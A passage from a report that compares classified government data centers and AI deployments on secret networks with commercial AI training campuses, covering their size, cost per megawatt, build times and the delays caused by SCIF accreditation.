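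The estimate covers design and construction, and Pringle's account does not mention computers. The estimate works out to roughly CA$25 million to CA$31 million per megawatt, but the notice does not specify whether the 60 megawatts is the IT load or the whole site's power. According to the notice, different parts of the center will have their own mechanical and electrical arrangements to suit different technologies. CSE may want ordinary servers in some halls and denser, liquid-cooled machines in others, though it has not said so.

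The government expects to invite bids in 2027 and has not announced an opening date. In Utah, planners allowed about four years from advertising the main contract to completing the project. On the same schedule, the Canadian center would open around 2031. CSE is still choosing a site. DCD places the project in Ontario, but the notice refers to the national capital region, which also includes part of Quebec.

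The government probably published the data center notice early to give companies time to seek security clearances, judging by its notice for another CSE project. Ontario Construction News' *Defence Construction Canada planning potential $300-million expansion at Communications Security Establishment* describes that project, Building 8, a planned extension to the agency's Ottawa headquarters that would cost CA$150 million to CA$300 million. The official notice for Building 8, CanadaBuys' *APN*, invites consultants and contractors to start the sponsorship process for clearances before the government asks for bids, and warns that they may not receive clearances in time, or at all.

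Starting clearances before the tender could shorten the project, because the government and contractors can do some of the security work while planners are still choosing a site. A build time measured from the construction contract would then leave out some of the time spent on security.

### Japan and the choice of an American supplier

Japan's government is considering an air-gapped cloud for sensitive data. *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Oracle was ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the competition for the work. Japan had not made a decision and could still divide the work among several companies. The article does not give the cost, term, number of sites, opening date or security standard. It is also unclear whether Japan would pay for new buildings, cloud services or both.

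The project is reportedly under way because the United States wants stronger protection against Chinese hacking before it shares more secrets with Japan. Japan may therefore have to satisfy American officials as well as its own. If the cloud holds intelligence from the United States, American officials could ask for protections close to those in ICD 705, even though that US directive does not govern Japanese buildings. Oracle already advertises American regions in facilities that follow ICD 705, so it could offer Japan a design that US agencies know.

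Oracle's reported lead is not strong evidence about its security, however, because Japan could choose the company for diplomatic reasons as much as technical ones. Stanciuc also attributes Oracle's appeal to the close relationship between its founder, Larry Ellison, and President Donald Trump.

Australia and Britain have shared intelligence with the United States for decades as members of the Five Eyes. Japan is not a member, so a Japanese contract would show that a country outside the group was also willing to let an American company hold some of its most sensitive data. It would not show whether a government would accept a supplier from outside its alliances, because all four companies in the contest are American.

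## AI computing in classified facilities, running and announced

Since 2024, American companies have installed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in clouds approved for Secret and Top Secret data. Two government laboratories also run clusters of AI-capable chips on classified networks. There is no public record of a large AI training run in any classified facility, although companies have announced plans to sell the computing power for one.

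### GPT-4 in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud

On May 2, 2024, Microsoft switched on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft said that no major language model had run fully apart from the internet before (Manson 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). About 10,000 people could in theory use the model.

Microsoft's work began in 2022 and took 18 months. William Chappell, the executive whose team did it, said they weren't sure how to approach it at first. The work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. This is the closest public case to converting commercial AI hardware for classified use, but it is unclear whether the Iowa machine joined the Top Secret cloud or Microsoft only used it to prepare the model. Microsoft gave no chip count and did not describe the building. If the machine did join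 the cloud, an official would have had to accredit the hall that houses it, and the project would be a direct precedent for upgrading an AI site after construction.

The model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. Chappell said Microsoft didn't want it to absorb secrets from one person's questions and later reveal them to someone else.

When the service went live, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Microsoft (2025) announced in January 2025 that 26 more products in its Top Secret cloud were authorized under ICD 503, including Azure OpenAI Service, which supplies OpenAI's models. The approval came a little over eight months after the launch, about as long as approval of Microsoft's finished Top Secret regions took in 2021. It is unclear what agencies could do with the model in the meantime, though they may have tested it on harmless data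 or used it under a temporary approval.

The authorized service presumably runs in the same accredited SCIFs as the rest of Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. If officials had accredited those SCIFs before the AI project began, the eight months went to approving the computers and software. An AI company that moved into a finished SCIF could face a similar wait.

The Pentagon authorized the same service for Secret data in early February 2025, according to an April announcement from Microsoft (2025).

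### Other companies' models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached classified networks through other companies' infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that under a 2024 deal, the defense software company Palantir and AWS ran the secure software and cloud services that hosted the models. A model developer therefore doesn't need its own classified data center, but it must let a partner hold a copy of its weights.

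On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the agreements cover Impact Level 6 (Secret) and Impact Level 7, which presumably covers more highly classified data. The agreements permit deployment, but some of the companies may have had nothing running at the time.

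Anthropic was missing from the list because of a dispute over its contract. The company wanted to rule out the use of its software for mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified systems from Anthropic to other suppliers, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael, who expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Military users of Palantir's Maven system had already switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok. Michael had an interest in making the switch sound easy, since he was defending the Pentagon's side of the dispute, but his account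 suggests that an agency can replace a finished model in months, far less time than it takes to build a new facility.

| Model | Where it runs | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Top Secret | Live May 2024, authorized January 2025 |
| OpenAI's models | Microsoft's Secret cloud | Secret | Authorized February 2025 |
| Gemini | Google's air-gapped cloud | Secret and Top Secret | On offer by May 2025 |
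| OpenAI's o3 | Venado supercomputer, Los Alamos | Classified Energy Department network | Running August 2025 |
| Claude | Palantir's software and Amazon's cloud | Classified Pentagon networks | Hosting deal 2024, mostly replaced by September 2026 |
| ChatGPT and Grok | Maven | Classified Pentagon networks | In use by September 2026 |

### Running a finished model and training one

An operator runs a finished model by loading its weights onto accelerators, and the weights don't change as the model answers questions. One copy of a large model may need only one or a few servers. To serve more users, the operator adds copies, which can run independently in different buildings, so cloud regions suit this work well.

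Frontier training needs thousands of tightly linked accelerators, so the successful deployment of GPT-4 in a Top Secret cloud is weak evidence that a SCIF could hold a training cluster. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a limited set of new data, is a much smaller job.

The services that officials authorized for Top Secret use in January 2025 included Azure Machine Learning, which lets users train open-source models or develop their own large language models, according to ExecutiveBiz. An agency could also use it to train a small program that sorts satellite images. Microsoft has not published how many accelerators the service can use, or whether any agency has trained a large model with it.

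Until 2026, commercial frontier models could process classified data but not be trained on it, according to The Decoder. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, MIT Technology Review reported in an article quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The training would happen in a data center accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and cleared company employees might see it in rare cases. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first.

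The plan appears to involve fine-tuning, since it starts with a copy of an existing model. Fine-tuning would take a small fraction of the computing needed to train the original, and a modest cluster in an existing SCIF might be enough.

Fine-tuning a model on classified data would also change the status of its weights. MIT Technology Review warned that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in a model. If that material were SCI, the government would presumably have to treat the new weights as SCI too, and ICD 705 would then apply to the facility that held them. The developer's original weights would remain unclassified.

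### El Capitan at Livermore

The closest hardware precedents are two supercomputers at laboratories of NNSA, the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency. Both machines operate under the department's own security rules rather than ICD 705. The machines therefore show that the government can secure and run large accelerator clusters, but not that an intelligence agency would accredit one as a SCIF.

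El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the larger of the two. It cost $600 million and runs classified simulations for maintaining US nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). That price probably excludes most of the building, because the machine sits in a large data center that also holds Tuolumne, a smaller version for unclassified work. The shared building is a useful precedent, though the laboratory has not publicly described how it separates the two machines.

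The technical reference page *El Capitan* lists 44,544 AMD accelerators, four in each of 11,136 computing nodes. Each AMD chip combines an accelerator with an ordinary processor. The machine draws up to 34.8 megawatts, or 30 megawatts while running the standard speed test for supercomputers. Tom's Hardware puts the maximum at more than 35 megawatts.

El Capitan fits into 87 cabinets, so each one draws about 400 kilowatts at peak. Power and cooling on this scale are among the main practical concerns about putting an AI cluster in a SCIF. Livermore's experience suggests that a classified facility can provide both, at least under the Energy Department's rules.

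Livermore set the machine up on an unclassified network and moved it later. LeGendre and Bertsch (2025), in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*, give the dates:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First computing hardware arrived | March 2024 |
| Last computing hardware arrived | May 2024 |
| Administrators got early access | June 2024 |
| Laboratory formally accepted the machine | October 2024 |
| Machine moved to the classified environment | March 2025 |

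The move came a year after the first delivery and five months after acceptance. Scientists used the machine for unclassified research during those five months, so the gap is a poor measure of how long security approval takes. The laboratory had to demonstrate at least three unclassified programs before it could certify the machine as ready. One simulated a wind tunnel on 4,096 nodes, or 16,384 accelerators.

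Staff from the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, installed the machine, and engineers could find and fix its early faults before classified data arrived. Both jobs would have been slower on a classified network. An AI developer could likewise commission a campus with test models, but it would need full security in place before it started training a model worth stealing.

El Capitan can also work as a single large machine. In its first official speed test, which took an hour and three-quarters, it reached 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 billion billion calculations a second. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that its speed in the November 2025 ranking was higher, at 1.809 exaflops. If staff measured that speed after the move in March, they ran one job across most of the machine inside the classified environment.

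None of this was frontier AI training. Livermore included neural network software in El Capitan's acceptance tests, but those tests took place before the machine became classified, and its main use is simulating physics.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, has run a leading AI model. It has 2,560 liquid-cooled Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining a processor with an accelerator, and another 920 chips without accelerators (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). An Nvidia executive called it a "frontier AI factory", though it has about one-seventeenth as many accelerators as El Capitan.

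Venado opened in April 2024 and spent about a year on unclassified science. Los Alamos National Laboratory had always planned to move it to a secure network, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). In January 2025 the laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. One of them, o3, was running on the classified network by August 28, about seven months after the partnership began and 16 months after Venado opened.

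Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three main weapons laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), share the machine. Their planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats, according to the agency's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025).

The arrangement put a private developer's weights on a computer that the government owns and protects. OpenAI evidently thought the protection was good enough for one of its best models, though neither side has published the terms. The arrangement did less to secure o3 as a whole. OpenAI had trained the model elsewhere and sold access to it commercially, so a thief could still target the copies outside Los Alamos.

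### Amazon's plan for 1.3 gigawatts

In November 2025 Amazon announced by far the largest plan for government AI computing, saying it would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. The new data centers would serve Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, its service for sensitive but unclassified government work. Customers would get AI chips from Amazon and Nvidia, and software for training and running models.

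Amazon called this the first AI and supercomputing infrastructure built specifically for the US government. That claim seems inconsistent with El Capitan and Venado, unless Amazon meant only commercial clouds.

Amazon planned to break ground in 2026 but gave no locations or detailed construction schedule, MeriTalk reported. It is unclear whether building has begun. In June 2026 Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public sector business, still described the 1.3 gigawatts as a "goal", according to Konkel. Amazon's summary of that month's announcements mentioned the $50 billion expansion but did not report any construction. The company may have started since then, or earlier without announcing it, since it has withheld the location of at least one Top Secret region.

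The classified share is also unknown, because Amazon has published only a single total, 1.3 gigawatts, for all three kinds of region. The classified part could be anything from a very small amount to most of it. Five percent would be 65 megawatts, the same as the design load of the computers at the Utah Data Center, and half would be 650 megawatts. Amazon also hasn't said whether the total is IT load or the power of whole sites.

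Amazon could build even the full amount without a gigawatt campus. It has two GovCloud regions, two Secret regions and two Top Secret regions. An even split among the six would give each about 217 megawatts, which Amazon might then divide among several data centers. It could instead concentrate the accelerators at one or two sites, which would suit training better. The announcement fits either design, so it is not yet evidence that anyone intends to build a classified training campus.

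### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave rents computing to leading AI developers, so it has more experience with training clusters than most government contractors. On July 30, 2026, it announced a collaboration with Leidos, a large defense and intelligence contractor. CoreWeave plans to offer its cloud for training and running models inside "SCIF-accredited data centers", using the same technology as its commercial service (CoreWeave, 2026).

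Leidos will lead cyber operations, the integration of the service with agencies' work, and what the announcement calls "secure architecture accreditation support". Leidos could prepare the designs and paperwork, but government officials would still decide on accreditation and authorization. "Secure architecture" may refer mainly to the computer systems, in which case CoreWeave might be planning to install its equipment in buildings that officials have already accredited.

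The announcement is a statement of intentions. It describes "features envisioned" and makes the design and amount of computing dependent on agencies' needs and federal budgets. It gives no site, capacity, opening date, customer or owner for the data centers. The companies had not yet signed definitive agreements, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026).

CoreWeave passed one gigawatt of active power across its business in early 2026. The Next Web, a news site, expects the classified part to be tiny by comparison because few places can legally house accredited racks. The lack of any announced capacity is consistent with that forecast. For now, the plan mainly shows that a company experienced in AI training sees a market for training in SCIFs.

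### The largest known classified cluster

El Capitan is the largest accelerator cluster publicly known to have operated in a classified facility, with 44,544 accelerators and a peak of about 35 megawatts. The largest classified training run is unknown. Microsoft's customers have had approved software for training models at the Top Secret level since January 2025, but no agency or company has published the size of a model trained there, the number of accelerators used or the length of a run.

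Larger classified clusters may exist. El Capitan is well documented partly because Livermore submits it to a public ranking of supercomputers, while the NSA has never disclosed what it installed in Utah or at Fort Meade. Either NSA center's design load could support a machine that draws as much power as El Capitan, with at least 25 megawatts to spare.

A one-gigawatt frontier training campus would have about 670 megawatts for its computers, about 19 times El Capitan's peak power. This estimate uses Epoch AI's implied 1.5-to-1 ratio of facility power to computer power. The gap in AI computing would probably be wider, because newer accelerators do more work per watt and AMD designed El Capitan's chips for physics simulations as well as AI.

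## Size, cost and build time compared with AI training campuses

El Capitan, the largest accelerator cluster publicly known to have run in a classified facility, draws about 35 megawatts at peak. One building at OpenAI's Abilene campus supports 103 megawatts, and the campus has eight of them. Cost and build time are harder to compare, because most figures for classified sites leave out the computers and most figures for AI campuses include them.

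### The sites side by side

The table compares the classified sites with four AI campuses that Epoch AI describes. *QTS Eagle Mountain* covers a Utah campus that the developer QTS is building, possibly for Meta. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers a Texas campus where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers an Indiana campus that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* covers a campus that Microsoft owns.

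The last column gives the time from groundbreaking, or from the first site work visible in satellite images, until the first computers were ready for use. Costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Site | IT load (MW) | Computer hall area (sq ft) | Cost | Includes computers? | Cost per MW | Months to first operation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Utah Data Center | 65 | 100,000 | $1.4 billion | No | $21.5 million | 33 |
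| Fort Meade computing center | About 60 | 70,000 | $792–861 million | No | $13.2–14.3 million | Unknown |
| El Capitan | 35 | Unknown | $600 million | Yes, but probably not the building | $17 million | Unknown |
| Amazon Top Secret-East | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft Top Secret regions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia's Top Secret Cloud | Unknown | Unknown | At least A$2 billion | Yes, with ten years of services | Unknown | Due 2027 |
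| Canada's planned center | 60, load type unclear | Unknown | CA$1.5–1.85 billion | Apparently not | CA$25–31 million | Not started |
| Amazon's US government plan | Nearly 1,300, load type unclear | Unknown | Up to $50 billion | Yes | $38.5 million | Unknown |
| QTS Eagle Mountain | 304 (projected) | Unknown | $11.5 billion | Yes | $37.8 million | 39 (projected) |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | Unknown | $31.2 billion | Yes | $37.9 million | 16 |
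| New Carlisle | 1,037 | Unknown | $39.3 billion | Yes | $37.9 million | 16 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | Unknown | $14.0 billion | Yes | $37.9 million | 33 |

The 33-month figure for Utah runs to October 2013, when the NSA was about to switch on some of its computers. Amazon brought Top Secret-East online 17 months after it won the contract, but nobody has published a construction start date for that region.

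Computer hall area is unknown for all four AI campuses. The closest figure is for Fairwater, whose three buildings have 1.2 million square feet under roof in total, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft builds world's most powerful AI datacenter in Wisconsin*. That figure would include plant rooms and offices as well as halls.

### How far apart the sizes are

New American data centers averaged 15 megawatts between 2010 and 2015, according to the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026). The NSA's Utah center, at 65 megawatts, was more than four times that size. By 2025 the average new data center had passed 65 megawatts.

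Epoch AI tracks 99 AI sites with a combined IT load of 15.7 gigawatts. They average about 159 megawatts each, more than the 125 megawatts that the Utah and Fort Meade centers were designed for together. The largest site in the directory, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has reached 1,246 megawatts, about 19 times the Utah center's design capacity.

The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute lists the NSA's center at 54 megawatts instead of 65. Its table gives IT load for some sites and nameplate capacity for others, so the lower number could mean that the NSA never installed some equipment or that the institute used a different source. At 54 megawatts, the center would have cost $25.9 million per megawatt.

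Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT load, according to Epoch AI. A campus with one gigawatt of facility power would have about 770 megawatts for its computers, 22 times El Capitan's peak power draw. Epoch AI's older prices imply a ratio of 1.5, which would leave 670 megawatts.

### Why Amazon's plan and the QTS campus cost the same per megawatt

Amazon's plan for government AI computing works out to $38.5 million per megawatt ($50 billion divided by 1,300 megawatts). The QTS campus, which has no announced classified role, works out to $37.8 million per megawatt ($11.5 billion divided by 304 megawatts). The difference is less than 2 percent, but these figures don't show that securing a data center to Top Secret standards costs almost nothing.

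The QTS figure is an estimate. Epoch AI multiplies each site's estimated IT load by a fixed price of $38 billion per gigawatt, regardless of location, chips or opening date, so all four campuses in the table have estimated costs of $37.8 million or $37.9 million per megawatt. The price was $44 billion per gigawatt when Epoch AI launched the directory. Comparing Amazon's plan with QTS therefore shows only that Amazon's total is close to a general estimate of what AI data centers cost.

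Both the investment and the capacity in Amazon's figure are uncertain. The company said it would invest "up to" $50 billion, and if it built all the capacity for $40 billion, the price would fall to $30.8 million per megawatt. Amazon also did not say whether 1.3 gigawatts is IT load or facility power. If it is facility power, the IT load would be about 1,000 megawatts and the price $50 million per megawatt, 32 percent above Epoch AI's rate, so the definition alone can determine whether Amazon appears to pay a large premium.

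The same problem affects QTS. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute lists QTS Eagle Mountain II at 650 megawatts of nameplate capacity. If this is the same campus, dividing $11.5 billion by 650 gives only $17.7 million per megawatt. The 650-megawatt figure may include later phases or equipment that does not run computers.

Amazon's plan also mixes classified regions with GovCloud, which is unclassified. If a tenth of the capacity were classified and its buildings cost twice as much as usual, the plan's average cost would rise by only $1.2 million per megawatt, or about 3 percent, which is too small to detect in an announcement that uses rounded figures.

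Even if the whole plan were classified, the high cost of chips would make the percentage difference in total cost much smaller. Epoch AI assigns $26 million of the $38 million per megawatt to servers and networks. The other $12 million covers land, buildings, power and cooling, and this is the part that walls, locks and shielding affect.

### What a premium on the building would add

The effect of a security premium depends on which costs it applies to. It could apply only to the building shell, meaning the walls, floors and roof, or to everything except the computers, including pipes, cables and generators. Shells were about 4 percent of Utah's construction estimate, and the same share of the $12 million would be about $0.5 million.

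| Security premium | Total per MW if only the shell costs more | Total per MW if everything except computers costs more | Rise in the total in the broad case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $38.0 million | $38.0 million | None |
| 20 percent | $38.1 million | $40.4 million | 6 percent |
| 50 percent | $38.3 million | $44.0 million | 16 percent |
| 100 percent | $38.5 million | $50.0 million | 32 percent |

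Accreditation would probably raise costs beyond the shell, because the SCIF rules also cover every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the perimeter. If it affected only the shell, even doubling the shell's cost would add little more than 1 percent to the price of a campus. In the broad case, a 20 percent premium is modest as a share of the total, but on a campus with 1,000 megawatts of IT load it would come to $2.4 billion, more than the construction budget of the Utah center.

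These figures cover construction only. Guards, cleared technicians and inspections add to running costs, and vetting the supply chain could also raise the price of the computers.

### Utah and Fort Meade at current prices

The two NSA centers' costs, adjusted for inflation, should be compared with Epoch AI's figure of $12 million per megawatt for everything except computers. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 45 percent since 2012, when the Utah center was about half built, so Utah's $21.5 million per megawatt is about $31 million in today's dollars. The same adjustment puts Fort Meade at $19 million to $21 million.

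Construction prices have risen faster than consumer prices. If they rose by 80 percent, the Utah data center would cost about $39 million per megawatt today, and Fort Meade's would cost $24 million to $26 million. On these assumptions, Utah's buildings would cost about 2.6 to 3.2 times as much per megawatt as those of a current AI campus, and Fort Meade's about 1.6 to 2.1 times as much.

Microsoft's spending suggests that $12 million per megawatt is about right, or slightly high. Lockwood, in *Mount Pleasant*, lists the first Fairwater site at 450 megawatts, 1.2 million square feet and $3.3 billion. Epoch AI's figure of 369 megawatts of IT load probably describes the same site without cooling and other overhead, since 450 is 1.22 times 369. If so, the $3.3 billion comes to $8.9 million per megawatt of IT load, which is far too little to include the chips. Lockwood gives $4 billion for a second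 site of similar scale, or about $11 million per megawatt.

The New Carlisle campus shows how much a headline price can depend on whether it includes the chips. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) puts the project at $11 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $39.3 billion for the part already running. The $11 billion may be a construction budget, or an early commitment that Amazon later exceeded.

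Security explains only part of the cost difference between the NSA centers and AI campuses. The Utah center has backup power for its full load and about 900,000 square feet of support space, and it is too small to spread those costs the way a gigawatt campus can. Fort Meade is the better comparison because it has less backup power. If security accounted for all of Fort Meade's extra cost over an AI campus, a similar premium today would raise the full cost of a campus by roughly 20 to 35 percent, but the true figure is almost certainly lower.

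### What military guides and market prices show

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives the most detailed public method for pricing accredited space. A planner chooses one option for each of five attributes: floor area, threat, radio shielding, location and available labor. Each option has one factor for construction and another for security labor. The planner adds up the factors and multiplies the sums by the price per square foot of an ordinary office building to get the extra cost of making the space a SCIF.

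For a SCIF of at least 50,000 square feet on a US site with a low or medium threat, the construction factor is 0.70 without shielding and 1.40 with it. The corresponding security labor factors are 0.80 and 0.90. The Corps' sample worksheet uses an office price of $252.40 per square foot, which gives the following additions in 2012 dollars.

| | Without shielding | With shielding |
|---|---:|---:|
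| Extra construction per sq ft | $177 | $353 |
| Security labor per sq ft | $202 | $227 |
| Total per sq ft | $379 | $581 |
| Total for Utah's 100,000 sq ft of halls | $38 million | $58 million |
| Total for Utah's 1 million sq ft main facility | $379 million | $581 million |

The added cost depends far more on how much of the site is accredited than on the type of wall used. Accrediting only the computer halls would add $0.6 million to $0.9 million per megawatt, or 3 to 4 percent of Utah's construction cost. Accrediting the whole main facility would add ten times as much, or 27 to 42 percent. These totals are probably too high, since a large building costs less per square foot than the small one in the sample.

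Shielding is the largest single uncertainty in construction because it doubles the factor. In a 2022 briefing, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, Cofer and Rau, an engineer and an architect at the Navy's construction command, warned that more projects were needing protection against stray signals. They said officials will not accredit a building that lacks the required TEMPEST measures. They also said a floor slab resting on the ground may not need complete shielding, which could save money. The slab makes up over 40 percent of the perimeter surface of a low building.

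Security labor can cost more than the SCIF construction it protects. In the Corps' sample, a $7.0 million brigade headquarters contains a 7,500-square-foot SCIF, which adds $1.5 million for construction and $1.7 million for security administration. The $1.7 million may overstate the cost for an American data center because, as Cofer and Rau note, the intelligence community's rules do not require construction surveillance technicians or cleared guards on domestic building sites.

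The Corps' model expired in 2014 and was only a planning tool, with an office building as its baseline. A data hall has far fewer conference rooms than an office but many more pipes and ducts. For more recent prices, Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones often above $1,000.

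At $500 per square foot, building Fairwater's 1.2 million square feet as a SCIF would add roughly $600 million, or $1.6 million per megawatt, which is 14 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the building cost. At $1,000 per square foot, it would add $1.2 billion, or 27 percent. These figures are too high in one respect, because they count the full price of a SCIF as an added cost even though Microsoft already had to pay for ordinary walls. They are too low in another if thousands of pipe and cable openings cost more to protect than the few in a typical office.

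Plante Moran, a consulting firm, also says that every worker on a SCIF project must be a US citizen and that builders need cleared labor throughout. The published rules for domestic sites are looser. The prices it gives may reflect what cautious officials demand in practice. If so, an AI campus built to the published minimum could cost less.

Utah's budget gives a similar range. Its explicit security lines made up 5 percent of construction cost, or 14 percent with the line for building enhancements included. Most of this evidence fits a security premium of about 5 to 30 percent on everything except the computers, which would add roughly 2 to 9 percent to the total cost of an AI campus. Fully shielding every building could raise the cost further.

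Military budgets may miss some of the cost. The standard prices for common building types in the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) include conduits for an alarm system but not installing the alarms. They also exclude electronic security systems and cybersecurity, which planners have to price separately. A building type normally needs at least three recent contract awards to get a standard price, and large classified data centers are probably too rare to qualify.

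No public audit or inspector general's report appears to separate the cost of accreditation from the other costs of a large data center. A good audit that did so would settle much of this.

### The supply of accredited space

Accredited space is scarce, so the Pentagon has started a program to build more. In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced the Secure Space Network, which will design, produce and deploy about 50 mobile SCIFs across the United States. The units will go to military bases, business support centers and other sites where companies without their own SCIF can do classified work.

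Officials explained that companies had named access to classified environments as a major barrier, and that fixed facilities "can require significant time and investment". Their organization is promoting the program, but they were also admitting that the existing system has not met demand. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*, noted that the Pentagon might eventually want more than 50 mobile SCIFs, since it plans a production line that it can expand quickly.

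The program is much smaller than a data center. The Department of War has not published the size of the units, but Area Development notes that a SCIF can be as small as a shipping container. If each were the size of a 40-foot container, all 50 would total about 16,000 square feet, less than one of Utah's four computer halls. The units are workspaces with information systems, and the announcement does not mention large-scale computing.

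A mobile unit also solves only the problem of space. Companies will still need their own facility security clearance to work on a classified contract, according to Holland &amp; Knight (2026). An AI developer that rented an accredited hall would likewise need its own clearance to do classified work there.

The program is somewhat encouraging for modular data halls because, if officials accept a standard mobile design, they might inspect later copies faster than the first. There is no evidence of this yet, since the announcement gives no delivery dates or approval times.

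### Years for Utah, months for AI campuses

The Utah center took 33 months from groundbreaking to the first computers, twice as long as the Abilene and New Carlisle campuses. Electrical failures caused about a year of that. The original plan allowed 21 months for the first hall, only five more than Abilene took for its first building.

Build times for AI campuses also vary widely. Microsoft began clearing land at Fairwater in July 2023 and opened the first building in April 2026, also 33 months later, with no known accreditation. QTS will take about 39 months if it opens at the end of 2026. Satellite images show site preparation continuing into September 2025, so much of that time passed before major construction began. Epoch AI expects the third building to take only 14 months from land clearing to operation.

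The fastest-built campus used an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land beside the building in February 2025, and the first cluster was running by October, less than eight months later. By June 2026, the site supported an estimated 946 megawatts.

Reported build times vary partly because sources use different start dates. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI counts from February 2024, when land clearing began, and estimates that seven buildings were operational by June 2025, 16 months later. DataCenterNews counts from a construction start in September 2024 and reports seven buildings running after seven months.

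Many of the end dates are estimates too. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a building becomes operational 150 days after its roof is complete, if power and cooling are in place. The 150 days cover interior work, racks and network connections.

The largest difference is in the work before groundbreaking. Design for the Utah center began in November 2008, 26 months before groundbreaking and almost five years before the first computers. Cofer and Rau report that the military locks in a construction budget three years before building starts. A private company building the campus with its own money would avoid this delay because it would not have to wait for Congress. Satellite images don't show the months that AI companies spend on design, land and power contracts, so their projects also take longer than the table suggests.

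The Navy's procedure for facilities that are entirely SCIFs would slow a campus down further. The Navy requires one contractor to finish the design before another bids to build it, because this gives officials time to refine the security requirements. But the Army Corps hired a single team to design and build the Utah center. An AI developer would want the Corps' approach, which lets construction begin before the design is complete.

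### The cost of waiting for approval

Microsoft waited about eight months for approval of its finished Top Secret regions, and in March 2026 an industry representative said SCIF accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months. How much this would delay an AI campus depends on when accreditation starts. If officials could begin when the roof was finished, the first 150 days would overlap with ordinary interior work. An eight-month process would then add about three months, and a 12-to-18-month process would add seven to 13 months.

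That overlap is optimistic, because inspectors cannot approve a perimeter until builders have installed and sealed its pipes and cables. They can inspect much of it earlier, though. Cofer and Rau advise project managers to arrange inspections throughout construction and to photograph seals, insulation and shielding before wallboard covers them.

Waiting is expensive mainly because chips lose value quickly. Colossus 2 brought about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors online in October 2025, and by April 2026 it had added as many of the newer GB300. Nvidia has released new or upgraded accelerators roughly once a year, so the newest chip can be superseded during a 12-to-18-month approval. The Utah project would have spanned about five such releases from the start of design to the first computers.

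If an owner writes off the $26 million of computers per megawatt over five years, each year the computers sit idle costs $5.2 million per megawatt. The table below compares that loss with a premium on the building.

| Months that installed computers sit idle | Loss per MW | Equivalent premium on everything except computers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | $1.3 million | 11 percent |
| 8 | $3.5 million | 29 percent |
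| 12 | $5.2 million | 43 percent |
| 18 | $7.8 million | 65 percent |

An eight-month wait with the computers installed could therefore cost about as much as the high end of the estimated construction premium. For Abilene's 824 megawatts, the wait would cost about $2.9 billion. The schedule therefore matters at least as much as secure construction for a developer that wants to control the cost of accreditation.

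The owner can avoid some of this loss by ordering the chips later, to arrive close to approval, although the empty building would still earn nothing. It could also run unclassified work in the meantime, as Livermore did with El Capitan for five months. An AI company could serve ordinary customers from the new hall if its accrediting official agreed and it could secure the equipment afterwards.

### Which delays grow with size

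| Source of delay | How it changes with the size of the site |
|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor and getting concept approval | Mostly fixed for each project |
| The company's own security clearance | Fixed |
| Congressional budgeting | Fixed, and only for government-funded construction |
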